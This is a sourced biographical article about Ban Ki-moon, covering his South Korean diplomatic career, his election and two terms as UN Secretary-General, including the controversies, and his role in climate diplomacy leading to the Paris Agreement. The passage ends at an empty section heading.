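# Ban Ki-moon: from South Korean diplomat and UN Secretary-General to deputy chair of The Elders

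## South Korea's foreign service and the 2006 election as UN Secretary-General

Ban Ki-moon (born 13 June 1944) is a South Korean diplomat who was the eighth Secretary-General of the United Nations from January 2007 to December 2016. He joined his country's foreign ministry in 1970 and was foreign minister from 2004 to 2006. From November 2018 to June 2025 he was deputy chair of The Elders, an independent group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007 to lobby and mediate on global problems. He is now an Elder Emeritus, a member who has stepped down from full-time duties. In 2023, the group began to call ungoverned artificial intelligence an existential threat, as it does nuclear weapons.

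### The office and how the UN fills it

The UN General Assembly and Security Council share the choice of a Secretary-General. Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, which had 192 members in 2006. The Security Council, which deals with threats to peace, has fifteen members. Ten serve two-year terms, and the other five (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent. Each permanent member can veto a Council decision, even when the other fourteen members support it.

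Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. In practice the Council decides, because it sends the Assembly a single name, following a 1946 Assembly resolution, and the Assembly has always approved that name, according to UN Watch's *Secretary-General Watch* (2006). A candidate needs nine of the fifteen Council votes and no veto. Before the formal vote, the Council holds secret straw polls in which each member marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion".

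The Secretary-General runs the UN's staff and may bring any threat to peace before the Security Council, but cannot command states. According to Carnegie Council's *Secretary or General?* (2007), the Secretary-General commands up to 100,000 peacekeepers in theory but "certainly not in practice", and depends on governments for legitimacy and resources. The office does have convening power, the ability to bring leaders together and set their agenda. Some governments prefer the role to be limited. During the 2006 campaign the American ambassador to the UN, John Bolton, several times described the post as a "chief administrative officer", and The Nation's *Ban’s First Challenge?* recalled a quip by American representatives that they wanted "more secretary and less general".

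### From New Delhi to Vienna

Ban joined the foreign ministry in May 1970, after graduating in international relations from Seoul National University. His first foreign post was New Delhi, which he reportedly chose over the United States because he could save more of his pay there and send it home. ABC 17 News' *Ban Ki-moon Fast Facts* lists him in India until 1978, but his official UN biography places him in the ministry's United Nations Division by 1975. In 1978 he went to New York as first secretary at South Korea's observer mission to the UN, which the country did not join as a full member until 1991. According to de Bréadún, in *The year of the rising Moon*, he was still there in October 1979, when the assassination of President Park Chung-hee ended the near-dictatorship under which Ban had spent most of his career so far.

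A confidential cable that the American embassy in Seoul sent to Washington on 18 July 2006, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2006), gives the fullest list of his later posts. Ban ran the foreign ministry's UN Division from 1980 to 1983 and also served in the ministry's International Organizations and Treaties Bureau. He earned a master's degree at Harvard in 1985 and then worked on American affairs, first at the South Korean embassy in Washington (1987–1990), then as head of the ministry's North American bureau, and then as deputy to the ambassador in Washington. He became deputy minister for policy planning in 1995, the president's national security adviser in 1996, and ambassador to Austria in 1998.

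Two of Ban's assignments in the 1990s concerned nuclear weapons. In 1992, as special adviser to the foreign minister, he was vice-chair of the South-North Joint Nuclear Control Commission. The two Koreas had just adopted a Joint Declaration on the Denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula, in which each renounced nuclear weapons and the enrichment and reprocessing plants that make their fuel. The commission was meant to arrange mutual inspections, but the two sides never agreed on how to conduct them. Ban cannot have stayed long, since his second Washington posting began the same year.

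In Vienna in 1999, Ban chaired the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization. The treaty bans all nuclear test explosions, but it comes into force only once a listed group of states has ratified it. Until then, the commission prepares for this, mainly by building the network of monitoring stations that would detect a secret test. The chair presides over governments but has no authority over them, a position similar to the one Ban later held as UN Secretary-General.

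### The communiqué of February 2001

Ban became vice minister in 2000. He lost the job the next year over a few lines about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, to which South Korea was not a party. The treaty limited the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. By early 2001 it was an obstacle to the national missile defence that the new American president, George W. Bush, wanted to build.

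Reports from the time show that the offending words were in a joint communiqué that President Kim Dae-jung and Vladimir Putin issued during Putin's visit to Seoul at the end of February, not in a memo or a public letter, as later retellings claim. The two leaders called the ABM Treaty a "cornerstone of strategic stability", according to the summary of the New York Times story in Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 28 February, 2001* (2001). They also hoped to see it "preserved and strengthened", according to the text in Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2001*, and appealed to other countries to ratify the test-ban treaty, whose commission Ban had chaired two years earlier.

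The timing was bad because Kim was to meet Bush in Washington on 7 March. Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, sent Seoul a sharp complaint. The foreign ministry retreated within days, explaining that support for the treaty did not mean opposition to missile defence. Sigal also cites a senior South Korean official who told the Korea Times that Seoul had shown Washington the draft beforehand and that Washington had not objected to the passage. If so, Ban was not solely responsible for the blunder.

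Kim nevertheless apologised publicly and dismissed Ban. Ban's aides had failed to delete the praise of the treaty, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ki-Moon, Ban*, which draws on an interview he gave the journalist Warren Hoge in 2006. "I was totally out of work for the first time in my life," Ban told Hoge. Some accounts add that the United States had already decided to abandon the treaty. It may have done so privately, but according to Kile's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, Bush did not announce the withdrawal until 13 December 2001, more than nine months after the communiqué.

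Ban expected to be sent to an embassy in some remote country. Instead, Han Seung-soo, who had become foreign minister in March 2001, made him his chef de cabinet, or chief of staff, for his year as president of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly was due to elect Han on 11 September, and the attacks on New York and Washington that day threw the session into confusion. The United Nations credits Ban with helping to secure the prompt adoption of the session's first resolution, which condemned the attacks. During the year, Ban learned in detail how the Assembly worked. He told Hoge that he would never have had the chance to become Secretary-General if the ministry had found him another embassy.

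### Foreign minister, 2004–2006

Ban became foreign policy adviser to the new president, Roh Moo-hyun, in 2003 and foreign minister on 17 January 2004. He was promoted because a quarrel about the United States had led his predecessor to resign, which many saw as a victory for the more anti-American members of Roh's government. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Korea Names Career Diplomat as Foreign Minister* presented Ban, a "soft-spoken moderate", as the man to calm the infighting.

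Ban's first test as foreign minister came in June 2004, when Islamist militants kidnapped and killed Kim Sun-il, a South Korean working in Iraq as an Arabic translator. Lawmakers in Seoul questioned Ban harshly, but he kept his post. He had pushed for South Korea to send troops to Iraq, which made him popular in Washington. In the cable published by Scoop, the American embassy listed the Iraq deployment among the matters on which "we turn to Ban" and called him "naturally sympathetic to all things American".

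North Korea took up more of Ban's time. Since 2003 the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States had been meeting in the Six-Party Talks, which China hosted, to end the North's nuclear weapons programme. On 19 September 2005 they adopted a joint statement in which North Korea committed to verifiable denuclearisation. In return, according to The Washington Times (2016), it would receive security assurances and economic aid, and eventually light-water reactors for civilian power once it had rejoined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. The United States declared that it had no intention of attacking or invading the North, and South Korea reaffirmed its 1992 pledge to keep nuclear weapons off its territory.

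Both The Washington Times and the United Nations give Ban a leading part in this agreement. Neither account is neutral, since the first is a tribute and the second is his employer's biography of him, and with six governments negotiating, his own contribution is hard to judge. The agreement soon stalled. A few days before the signing, the United States had accused a bank in Macau of helping North Korea counterfeit hundred-dollar bills and announced sanctions against it. The North called this hostile and, according to the Wilson Center, refused to return to the talks until Washington lifted the sanctions.

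### The 2006 race

Kofi Annan's second term was to end on 31 December 2006. Under an informal custom of regional rotation, it was Asia's turn to supply his successor, and China, which had a veto, had signalled early that it would accept only an Asian candidate, according to The Washington Times (2006). Ban declared his candidacy in February. Few observers took him seriously at first, but his post as foreign minister gave him good reasons to travel. By mid-July he had visited fourteen of the fifteen Council members, as the embassy noted in the cable that Scoop published. The exception was Japan, which was quarrelling with Seoul over the Liancourt Rocks, islets that both countries claim, and was due to chair the Council in October.

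According to the same cable, Ban presented himself as a "harmonizer" and a reformer of UN management. In June he surprised the new UN Human Rights Council by criticising North Korea directly, which Seoul had usually avoided. As evidence that he was a reformer, his aides cited the foreign ministry, where he had imposed retirement at sixty and limited ambassadors to two missions each. The embassy's diplomats were unconvinced, observing that South Korea's economy had grown so fast that Ban had never needed to cut anything. However, they did not doubt his attitude to the United States. Ban thought the race would depend on Washington and Beijing, and on 18 July he told the ambassador that his candidacy could falter if the Americans stayed silent much longer.

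Six rivals eventually stood against him. The strongest was Shashi Tharoor of India, the UN's head of communications. The Council held four straw polls:

| Straw poll, 2006 | Ban: encourage / discourage / no opinion | Tharoor: encourage / discourage / no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July | 12 / 1 / 2 | 10 / 2 / 3 |
| 14 September | 14 / 1 / 0 | 10 / 3 / 2 |
| 28 September | 13 / 1 / 1 | 8 / 3 / 4 |
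| 2 October | 14 / 0 / 1 | 10 / 3 / 2 |

Ban's lead drew complaints from rivals that South Korea was using its economic weight to collect votes, as The Irish Times' *S Korean minister has edge in race for UN chief* reported after the third poll. President Roh had just signed trade and tourism agreements in Greece, which held the Security Council's presidency that month, and Ban had become the first senior South Korean minister to visit Congo, another Council member, since its independence in 1960. An investigation by The Times of London, as summarized by the Indian news site Rediff (2006), also listed an $18 million pledge for education in Tanzania and the gift of a grand piano to Peru, both of which had Council seats.

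Ban called the insinuations "groundless". He said he had planned the Greek visit long before, to balance a similar mission to Turkey, and that the trip to Congo was part of an effort to reach countries Korea had neglected. The South Korean embassy in London added that Seoul had decided in 2002 to raise its aid to poorer countries. That may be so, but according to the cable in Scoop, Seoul announced in March, while Roh was touring Africa with Ban, that it would increase its aid to the continent from $31 million to $100 million by 2008, and South Korean officials told the Americans that Roh had used the tour to ask for support for Ban's candidacy. This establishes that the government mixed aid with campaigning, but not that any country sold its vote.

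One member had discouraged Ban in each of three polls, but the ballots were identical, so nobody could tell whether it was a permanent member, whose opposition would end his candidacy. The Council settled this on 2 October by giving permanent members blue ballots and the others white ones. Ban received fourteen encouragements, no discouragement and one "no opinion". World Politics Review's *South Korean Cements Support in U.N. Race* reported that the "no opinion" came from a non-permanent member. De Bréadún names Japan, which is plausible given its quarrel with Seoul, though the vote was secret.

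At least one permanent member opposed every other candidate. Tharoor received ten encouragements, one more than the number of votes the Charter requires, but one of his three opponents held a veto (the United States, by his later account), so he could not win however many other members he persuaded. He withdrew the same day. The trade and aid deals can explain only part of Ban's success, because the countries named in the complaints were elected members, and the five governments that could have stopped him had other reasons to let him through.

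The American reasons for supporting Ban are the best documented. He had been helpful over Iraq, and although he supported the International Criminal Court and favoured a softer line on North Korea than Washington did, Bolton said he was "very pleased" with the poll. China had wanted an Asian Secretary-General, and its ambassador, Wang Guangya, praised Ban as "low-key but firm". France had worried about his command of French, and he took lessons. The Washington Times (2006) called him "more of a consensus candidate than a passionate first choice". That seems fair, and a consensus candidate is in a strong position when any of five countries can veto the choice.

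The remaining rivals had withdrawn by 5 October. On 9 October the Council recommended Ban by acclamation, though North Korea's announcement of a nuclear test overshadowed the news. The Assembly appointed him on 13 October, also by acclamation. He promised the delegates "ceaseless efforts to build bridges and close divides", according to UN News' *Ban Ki-moon appointed next UN Secretary-General by acclamation* (2006). He left the foreign ministry on 10 November and took over from Annan on 1 January 2007.

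## Ten years as Secretary-General: conflicts, development, reform and criticism

### Darfur

Ban called Darfur, in western Sudan, the top humanitarian priority of his term. Rebels there had been fighting government troops and the allied Janjaweed militias since 2003. By March 2007 the war had killed more than 200,000 people and driven at least two million from their homes, according to UN News' *Darfur*. The African Union had about 7,000 soldiers in the region, far too few to protect it. The plan was for a much larger joint UN and African Union force, but peacekeepers normally need the host government's consent. Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, had first backed the idea and then wavered.

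Ban spent his first months trying to persuade Bashir. Mail & Guardian's *Ban calls for 'urgent deployment' of Darfur force* (2007) reported that the two talked for ninety minutes at a summit in Addis Ababa on 29 January, and that Ban sensed a new willingness to cooperate. They met again in Riyadh on 28 March, with King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia and the heads of the African Union and the Arab League. "I think we broke the stalemate," Ban told reporters afterwards.

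Press accounts differed on what Ban had won. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan agrees to accept more peacekeepers in Darfur* (2007) reported that Bashir had accepted up to 20,000 troops. The paper's *UN, Sudan to work for peace, but no deal on Darfur force* (2007), published the same day, reported that Ban had apparently failed to win Bashir's consent to a UN force. Both accounts can be right, because Ban had accepted Sudan's demand that the African Union supply the soldiers and the UN only logistical support. Ban kept up the pressure with a letter and a telephone call in May, and Sudan's ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that his government disagreed with nothing in the letter.

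On 31 July the Security Council voted unanimously for a joint force, UNAMID, of about 26,000 soldiers and police. The British ambassador credited Ban and the African Union's Alpha Oumar Konaré with getting Sudan to agree, according to the official record, UN Security Council's *5727th meeting* (2007). Ban warned the Council that the operation would fail if Sudan's government did not prove "a good-faith partner".

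UNAMID took over in Darfur in January 2008, and the UN hoped to have 80 per cent of the force in place within a year. In October it had only about 10,000 people in uniform (UNAMID, 2008). At the end of December it had 12,374 soldiers, or 63 per cent of its authorised military strength, according to the UN's *Secretary-General confirms 63 per cent deployment of hybrid operation in Darfur* (2008). Ban was still appealing for helicopters in February 2009. RNZ reported that the force needed 24 for an area the size of Spain, and that at one point its only offer was five from Ethiopia. It added that commentators blamed the delays on both Sudanese obstruction and UN bureaucracy. The UN's head of peacekeeping, Alain Le Roy, told the Security Council that the force had been "much too slow" to improve ordinary people's lives, the Sudan Tribune reported.

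Ban had persuaded President Bashir to consent, but the soldiers and helicopters belonged to dozens of other governments, and Ban had little leverage over them. According to The Washington Diplomat's *Former UN Secretary General offers insights and critiques of his term*, his memoir *Resolved* (2021) blames Bashir for obstructing relief and the Security Council for failing to act between 2003 and 2007. Most of that period was before Ban took office.

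### Myanmar

Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar on 2 May 2008. Three weeks later, UN estimates of the dead ranged from 70,000 to more than 100,000. On the day Ban was to meet Senior General Than Shwe, the leader of the ruling junta, *What Mr. Ban Can Do for Burma* (DiMaggio, 2008) noted that the junta was keeping most foreign aid workers out and that Than Shwe had reportedly ignored Ban's calls and messages.

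The junta had already agreed to let relief workers under the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) distribute international supplies, and had cleared nine World Food Programme helicopters to fly, according to remarks by Ban that the United Nations published. On 23 May Ban met Than Shwe in the capital, Nay Pyi Taw. He told reporters afterwards that the general had agreed to admit all aid workers "regardless of nationalities" (*Secretary-General's remarks to the press after his meeting with Senior General Than*). The government also agreed to let relief agencies use Yangon's airport as a hub. Two days after the meeting, Ban attended a donors' conference in Yangon.

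Ban announced a promise, which does not show how quickly the visas followed. ASEAN also deserves part of the credit. Still, the ruler had refused to take Ban's calls and then made a large concession to him in person, which is good evidence that the visit mattered.

### Libya and Syria

When civil war broke out in Libya in 2011, Ban called for a ceasefire and a negotiated settlement. He often spoke against military action, but conceded that foreign forces would have no choice but to protect Libyans if Muammar Gaddafi refused to stop fighting. The Security Council authorised force in March, with Russia and China abstaining, and by October the rebels, helped by NATO aircraft, had overthrown and killed Gaddafi. Russia and China complained that the West had used a mandate meant for protecting civilians to change a government.

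In October 2011 Russia and China vetoed a resolution condemning the Syrian government's violence. This was the first of several vetoes, which left Ban with mediation as his main tool. He asked first Kofi Annan, his predecessor, and then the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi to broker a settlement. In January 2014 he convened a peace conference in Switzerland between the government and the opposition, but the war continued. In June 2016 he was holding off on a third round of talks that year because he did not want "talks for the sake of talks", according to UNifeed's *UN / BAN KI-MOON* (2016). In *Resolved* he blames President Bashar al-Assad and the outside powers that treated Syria as a "geostrategic prize".

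Ban makes a similar complaint about Sri Lanka, where a long civil war ended in 2009. He writes angrily that the conflict killed 100,000 civilians "without even a Security Council resolution". However, the Charter allowed him to bring the conflict before the Council himself in the war's last months, so part of the complaint applies to him. His spokesman Farhan Haq defended him, telling a reporter that it would be hard to find a leader who had "pushed harder" on Sri Lanka or climate change (PRI, 2016).

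### Reform, women's rights and development

Ban had campaigned as a reformer of UN management, and in his first month he proposed splitting the peacekeeping department in two and merging the disarmament department with the one for political affairs. Many members of the General Assembly resented his request for rapid approval. Developing countries particularly disliked the merger, partly because of rumours that he would put an American diplomat, B. Lynn Pascoe, in charge of the combined department.

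Ban then consulted the ambassadors at length and dropped the merger, though Pascoe still became head of political affairs. In mid-March 2007 the Assembly backed the other proposal, under which one department would direct peacekeeping operations and a new one would supply them. In *Resolved* Ban recalls that people compared his reforms to "painting a battleship on the high seas". Peacekeeping was growing at the time, and when he left office the UN had about 100,000 peacekeepers in the field and spent $8 billion a year on them.

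He also promised to promote women, and in his first year they held more of the UN's top posts than ever. In July 2010 the Assembly merged four small UN bodies into UN Women, an agency for women's equality. Ban had supported the merger, and he chose Michelle Bachelet, a former president of Chile, as the agency's first head.

The largest project of his second term was a new set of development goals. In 2000 the UN had set eight Millennium Development Goals to run until 2015, which included reducing extreme poverty and hunger and combating AIDS and malaria. Ban set up groups to monitor progress and prepare a successor, and after several years of negotiation the Assembly approved seventeen Sustainable Development Goals in September 2015. The new goals also cover peace and justice, and they apply to rich countries as well as poor ones, which Ban praises as "radical universality". He wanted wording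 that "left no room to hide", but the goals are not legally binding, and governments face no penalty for missing them.

In May 2016 Ban held the first World Humanitarian Summit, in Istanbul, which he had announced more than four years earlier. His report for the summit drew on consultations with more than 23,000 people in 153 countries. It urged governments to prevent conflicts and to end the need for aid rather than simply deliver more of it. Angela Merkel of Germany was the only leader from the G7, a group of rich donor countries, who attended.

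### Gay rights

On 2 January 2007, at his first meeting with the press as Secretary-General, Ban declined to condemn the death sentence on Saddam Hussein and said capital punishment was for each member state to decide. This contradicted the UN's long-standing opposition to the death penalty. Within days, his spokesperson urged Iraq not to execute two of Saddam's co-defendants.

He was much less deferential about gay rights. On 7 March 2012, in a speech titled "The Time Has Come", he urged the UN Human Rights Council to do more against homophobia, and a group of delegates walked out during the speech. At a later Human Rights Day event in New York, he called it "an outrage" that 76 countries, by his count, still criminalized homosexuality. In April 2013 he said that religion, culture and tradition could never justify denying basic rights. The speeches did not change any laws, but they are hard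 to reconcile with the view that Ban avoided offending governments.

### The oversight dispute

The harshest attack on Ban came from Inga-Britt Ahlenius, one of his own senior officials. A former auditor-general of Sweden, she ran the Office of Internal Oversight Services, which audits UN departments and investigates corruption. When she left in July 2010, she sent Ban a confidential 50-page report, which soon reached The Washington Post. She called his actions "not only deplorable, but seriously reprehensible" and wrote that the UN's secretariat was "in a process of decay" (Lynch, 2010, *Departing U.N. Official Calls Ban's Leadership 'deplorable' in 50-page Memo*).

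Ahlenius and Ban disagreed over who controlled her office. The General Assembly had given it "operational independence" in 1994 but had also placed it under the Secretary-General's authority. Ahlenius accused Ban of trying to set up a rival investigations unit and of stopping her from hiring Robert Appleton, a former American prosecutor whose task force had uncovered corruption in peacekeeping missions. Ban's chief of staff, Vijay Nambiar, replied that her independence did not excuse her from "the standard rules of recruitment". Ban's advisers said she had not properly considered women for the job and that the final choice was Ban's.

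Ban's side gave answers about the rival unit that are hard to reconcile. Nambiar told the Post that the unit was intended to strengthen the fight against corruption. Two days later Angela Kane, the UN's head of management, denied that Ban had tried to create one and said the idea came from a request by governments in 2005, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Leaked Internal Memo by Outgoing Under-Secretary-General* (2010). IPS's *U.N.'s Message to Whistleblowers* (2010) reported that Nambiar later wrote a seven-page rebuttal blaming Ahlenius for the decline of her own office, and that she replied with five more pages. The office was in poor shape. Its investigations division had been without a chief since 2006, before Ban arrived, and the post was still empty three and a half years into his term.

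Ban said little in public beyond regretting the leak, and he kept the support of governments. He announced on 6 June 2011 that he would seek a second term, and nobody stood against him. The Security Council recommended him unanimously on 17 June, and the Assembly reappointed him by acclamation four days later.

### The Saudi-led coalition

Each year the Secretary-General publishes a list of armed forces and groups that gravely violate children's rights in war. In June 2016 the list included the Saudi-led coalition fighting the Houthi rebels in Yemen. UN investigators had found it responsible for 60 per cent of the 785 children killed there the year before, according to The New Arab's *UN chief slams Saudi pressure over child rights blacklist*. On 6 June, days after the report came out, Ban took the coalition off the list pending a joint review with its members. Human rights groups accused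 him of giving in to Saudi Arabia.

Three days later Ban largely confirmed it. He said that countries might, "as was suggested to me", withdraw money from many UN programmes, and that millions of children in places such as South Sudan, Syria and the Palestinian territories would suffer. He called the pressure "unacceptable", stood by the report's findings and accepted the criticism as "due". According to the American Society of International Law, the Saudi ambassador denied making threats.

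Ban defended himself by saying he was "the chief administrative officer of this organization" and had to keep its relief work going. John Bolton had used the same title in 2006 to argue for a modest Secretary-General. Ban's reasoning is defensible if the threat was real, but it also means any large donor could get off the list by making a similar threat.

### Cholera in Haiti

Cholera broke out in Haiti in October 2010, nine months after an earthquake devastated the capital. The country had been free of the disease until UN peacekeepers arrived from Nepal, where there was an outbreak. Their base often leaked waste into a river, and the first people to fall ill lived nearby, according to Pulse Nigeria's *UN apologizes for role in 2010 cholera outbreak*. Over the next six years, the epidemic infected nearly 800,000 people and killed more than 9,000.

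In November 2011, 5,000 of the victims sought compensation through the UN's internal claims procedure, according to the Institute for Justice and Democracy in Haiti (IJDH, 2021), which represented them with two law firms. The UN took fifteen months to reject the claims and then refused mediation, so in October 2013 the lawyers sued the UN and Ban in a federal court in New York.

The UN claimed immunity under a 1946 convention that protects it from lawsuits in national courts but also requires it to provide another way of settling private claims. The victims argued that the UN could not claim immunity because it had failed to provide that alternative. A judge dismissed their case in January 2015, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in August 2016. Ban maintained that immunity did not reduce the UN's moral responsibility. Philip Alston, an independent UN expert on human rights, called the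 UN's refusal to accept legal responsibility "morally unconscionable, legally indefensible" and self-defeating.

On 1 December 2016, a month before leaving office, Ban apologised to the Haitian people in Creole, French and English. "We are profoundly sorry for our role," he told the General Assembly, according to the UN text of his *Remarks to the General Assembly on a New Approach to Address Cholera* (2016). He said the UN had not done enough about the cholera outbreak and its spread, but he did not say that its peacekeepers had started it. According to IBTimes UK, a written report he issued the same day came closer to saying so, naming personnel at the peacekeepers' base as "the most likely source".

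Ban also asked governments for about $400 million over two years to fight cholera and help the people and communities it had hurt most. Contributions were voluntary, and he warned that without them the UN would have "only good intentions and words". By June 2021 the fund had received less than $20 million, according to Gladstone (2021), a New York Times journalist who reviewed the Haiti chapter of *Resolved*. Several diplomats had told Ban that their governments would not pay for the UN's negligence.

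In the memoir Ban accepts that there is "no doubt" the Nepalese peacekeepers let waste contaminate the river. Yet he calls the lawsuit "fraudulent" and an attempt "to extort money from the United Nations", and says he was shocked when 500 Haitians sued for $40 billion in 2011. IJDH pointed out that the suit was filed in 2013, had five named plaintiffs and specified no sum. The New York Times corrected its article, and the publisher agreed to correct the book, according to IJDH's *Former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's 2021 Memoir Resolved*. The date matters because the victims had spent nearly two years seeking a settlement before they went to court.

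### The quiet diplomat

In May 2016 The Economist called Ban "the dullest—and among the worst" of the Secretaries-General and "loth to stand up to the big powers". Some who knew his work thought such critics mistook his quiet manner for weakness. The Japanese diplomat Kiyotaka Akasaka compared him to a sage in Eastern philosophy, and the South African lawyer Nicholas Haysom said Ban often spoke out but the media failed to report it. According to Papenfuß (2022), in *Memoiren eines unverbesserlichen Optimisten*, Ban's own model was water, which flows around every obstacle and can be as hard as ice or as light as steam.

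One UN official rejected even the claim that Ban was good at quiet diplomacy. The official said Ban would greet leaders in their own language and then read out his talking points without any small talk. That may be true of many meetings, but Than Shwe and Bashir both made concessions after meeting him.

The charge about the big powers is harder to answer. Ban published *Resolved* in 2021, ten years after he last needed the permanent members' votes. In the book, he calls it "egregious" for a government to veto a resolution for domestic or strategic reasons, and he describes the failure to modernise the Security Council's membership as the most damaging of the UN's frustrations.

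## Climate diplomacy: the Paris Agreement and the climate bodies he led afterwards

In a 2021 Grist interview, *Ban Ki-moon wants to solve climate change with kindness*, Ban called the Paris Agreement of December 2015 "my proudest accomplishment". He had no vote on the agreement, which governments negotiated at the COP, a yearly conference held under a 1992 UN convention. Governments decide there by consensus, so a few determined objectors can block an agreement. As Secretary-General, Ban could only address the conference, telephone presidents and invite them to meetings, which he did for nine years.

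### The 2007 speech and the appeal to Bush

As foreign minister, Ban had dealt mostly with North Korea, and few people expected him to take up climate change. Shortly before his swearing-in, he told Tim Wirth, then president of the United Nations Foundation, that climate change and empowering women would be his two highest priorities. Wirth recalled in Inquirer News' *AP interview* (2015) that he was astonished.

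On 1 March 2007 Ban addressed a student conference in the General Assembly hall, his first speech from that podium since he took office. He said that for his generation a nuclear winter (the global cooling that could follow a nuclear war) had seemed "the leading existential threat", and that the danger war posed to humanity was "at least matched by the climate crisis and global warming", according to the UN text of *Secretary-General's address to UNIS-UN Conference on Climate Change*. The UN's press office wrote in its headline that he had compared climate change to the "cold war-era nuclear threat", according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Secretary-General, addressing student conference, compares challenge of climate change* (2007). Ban made that comparison only by implication, because the danger he compared with climate change was war in general.

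He also told the students that governments had treated climate change as a purely environmental matter for too long. He said droughts, flooded coasts and lost farmland were likely to become "a major driver of war and conflict". That would make climate change a problem for presidents and prime ministers, and much of Ban's later diplomacy was an attempt to get them to take it up. RFE/RL's *UN's Ban Says Climate Change As Dangerous As War* (2007) reported that he urged the United States to take the lead, but the UN text refers only to "the industrialized countries from which leadership is most needed".

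George W. Bush was the hardest president to persuade. His government had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty limiting rich countries' emissions, partly because it exempted China and India. Ban raised climate change at their first meeting, in January 2007, although it was not on the agenda and his UN advisers had recommended against it. Bush reacted defensively and pointed to China, according to Grist.

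Ban then called a climate summit in New York for 24 September and invited Bush in person at the White House. More than 80 national leaders came. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. chief kicks off climate summit with call for action* reported that Bush at first declined, then attended only the dinner after a personal plea from Ban. That same week, Bush held a rival conference in Washington for 15 of the largest polluters. His administration wanted each country to set its own limits, free of any UN treaty.

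### Bali, 2007

Kyoto's limits were to run out in 2012. The Bali conference in December 2007 was meant to open negotiations on a successor and set a deadline of 2009. Ban prepared for it by visiting Antarctica, the Amazon and Lake Chad, and by meeting or telephoning the leaders of the United States, China, India, Russia, Brazil and Australia, according to UN News' *UN Climate Change Conference is 'test of our collective will'* (2007).

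The talks ran past their closing time. The Indonesian chairman summoned Ban and Indonesia's president, Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, to plead with the delegates, according to a press account that the blog Crooks and Liars reposted in *Drama and intrigue in Bali* (2007). The United States opposed an Indian proposal that would have strengthened rich countries' duty to help poorer ones with clean technology. South Africa asked the Americans to reconsider, and one developing country after another supported it. The Americans gave in after Papua New Guinea told them to lead or get out of the way.

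Ban later gave another explanation. He told the Associated Press that Bush, in the last days of his presidency, had invited him to dinner and told him about a call from the head of the American delegation, who wanted instructions. Bush said he had replied, "Do what the secretary-general of the U.N. wants to do."

The story rests on Ban's memory of a private conversation, and the public pressure in the hall could alone explain the reversal. Both explanations could be true, since a delegation under that much pressure would have had good reason to telephone the president. The United States did not concede everything. The European Union had wanted explicit emission targets, but the final text put them only in a footnote, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Climate talks stumble with deal in sight*.

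### Copenhagen, 2009

Ban helped persuade the next American president, Barack Obama, to attend the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, where governments were supposed to finish the new treaty. Rich countries wanted commitments from China and India, while developing countries wanted to keep Kyoto's division between rich and poor. Officials had settled very little by the time more than a hundred leaders arrived at the end of the conference. In the last hours, Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord. Several governments that had not taken part in the drafting objected to it, and the conference only "took note" of it.

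Ban told the Associated Press, "From the failure of Copenhagen, we learned a great lesson." The lessons included having every country write its own plan and aiming for a universal agreement by 2015. The Copenhagen accord had already invited countries to list their own pledges. The Cancún conference of 2010 made those pledges part of the formal process, and the Durban conference of 2011 set the 2015 deadline.

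### From New York to Paris

Ban spent these years trying to involve people who did not normally attend climate talks. He asked to attend the annual meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, which no Secretary-General had done before, to press finance ministers for the $100 billion a year that rich countries had promised poorer ones by 2020. He also pressed Obama for money that the United States had pledged to a climate fund. Grist noted that Obama's memoir compares Ban to a "nerdy kid who's too nice to reject".

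On 23 September 2014 Ban held a second leaders' summit in New York, which about a hundred heads of state and government attended. Because it was outside the formal negotiations, the leaders did not have to agree on a text and could each announce what their country would do. Two days earlier Ban had joined Al Gore, the primatologist Jane Goodall and hundreds of thousands of others in the People's Climate March through Manhattan. This was unusual for a Secretary-General, since the marchers were protesting against the inaction of the governments he worked for.

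The summit's effect is hard to judge. The most important step that year came in November, when Obama and President Xi Jinping jointly announced their countries' targets in Beijing. China said its emissions would peak around 2030, and the United States promised to cut its own by at least 26 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025. American and Chinese officials had been working on this for months, so Ban's summit at most gave them a deadline.

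Before the 2015 Paris conference, Ban held monthly videoconferences on strategy with the leaders of France, the host, and Peru, which had hosted the 2014 conference. Germany's leader joined later. The group decided to bring world leaders in at the start to give the negotiators instructions, rather than at the end as in Copenhagen, and about 150 leaders came.

Ban counted about half a dozen possible "spoilers". Nicaragua had refused to submit a plan, arguing that rich countries should have to make deeper cuts, and on the last day its delegate threatened to block the agreement. According to Grist's summary of *Resolved*, Ban and President François Hollande telephoned Pope Francis for help but got no answer. The delegate then offered to let the agreement through if Ban visited Nicaragua before the end of the year, and Ban accepted. "I would have done anything," he says. The account he gave the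 Associated Press that December does not mention the promised visit. In it, the Nicaraguans said "we will not block", and the French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, immediately brought down his gavel.

### How the agreement works

The Paris Agreement sets a common goal of holding global warming "well below" 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying for 1.5°C, but it does not divide the necessary emissions cuts among countries. Each government writes its own plan, called a "nationally determined contribution", and must submit a more ambitious one every five years. Governments report their emissions under shared rules. Every five years, they also compare their combined progress with the temperature goal in a "global stocktake", the first of which ended in 2023.

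A country has a legal duty to submit a plan, but not to achieve the target in it. The agreement's compliance committee can offer advice but cannot punish anyone. Governments chose this design because binding targets had failed. The American Senate would not have approved them, and China and India would not have accepted them. Each country sets its own limits, as Bush had asked in 2007, but it does so inside a UN treaty and has to show the others its results. The weakness is that if the plans add up to too little, the only remedy is pressure from other governments and from voters at home.

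### Bringing it into force

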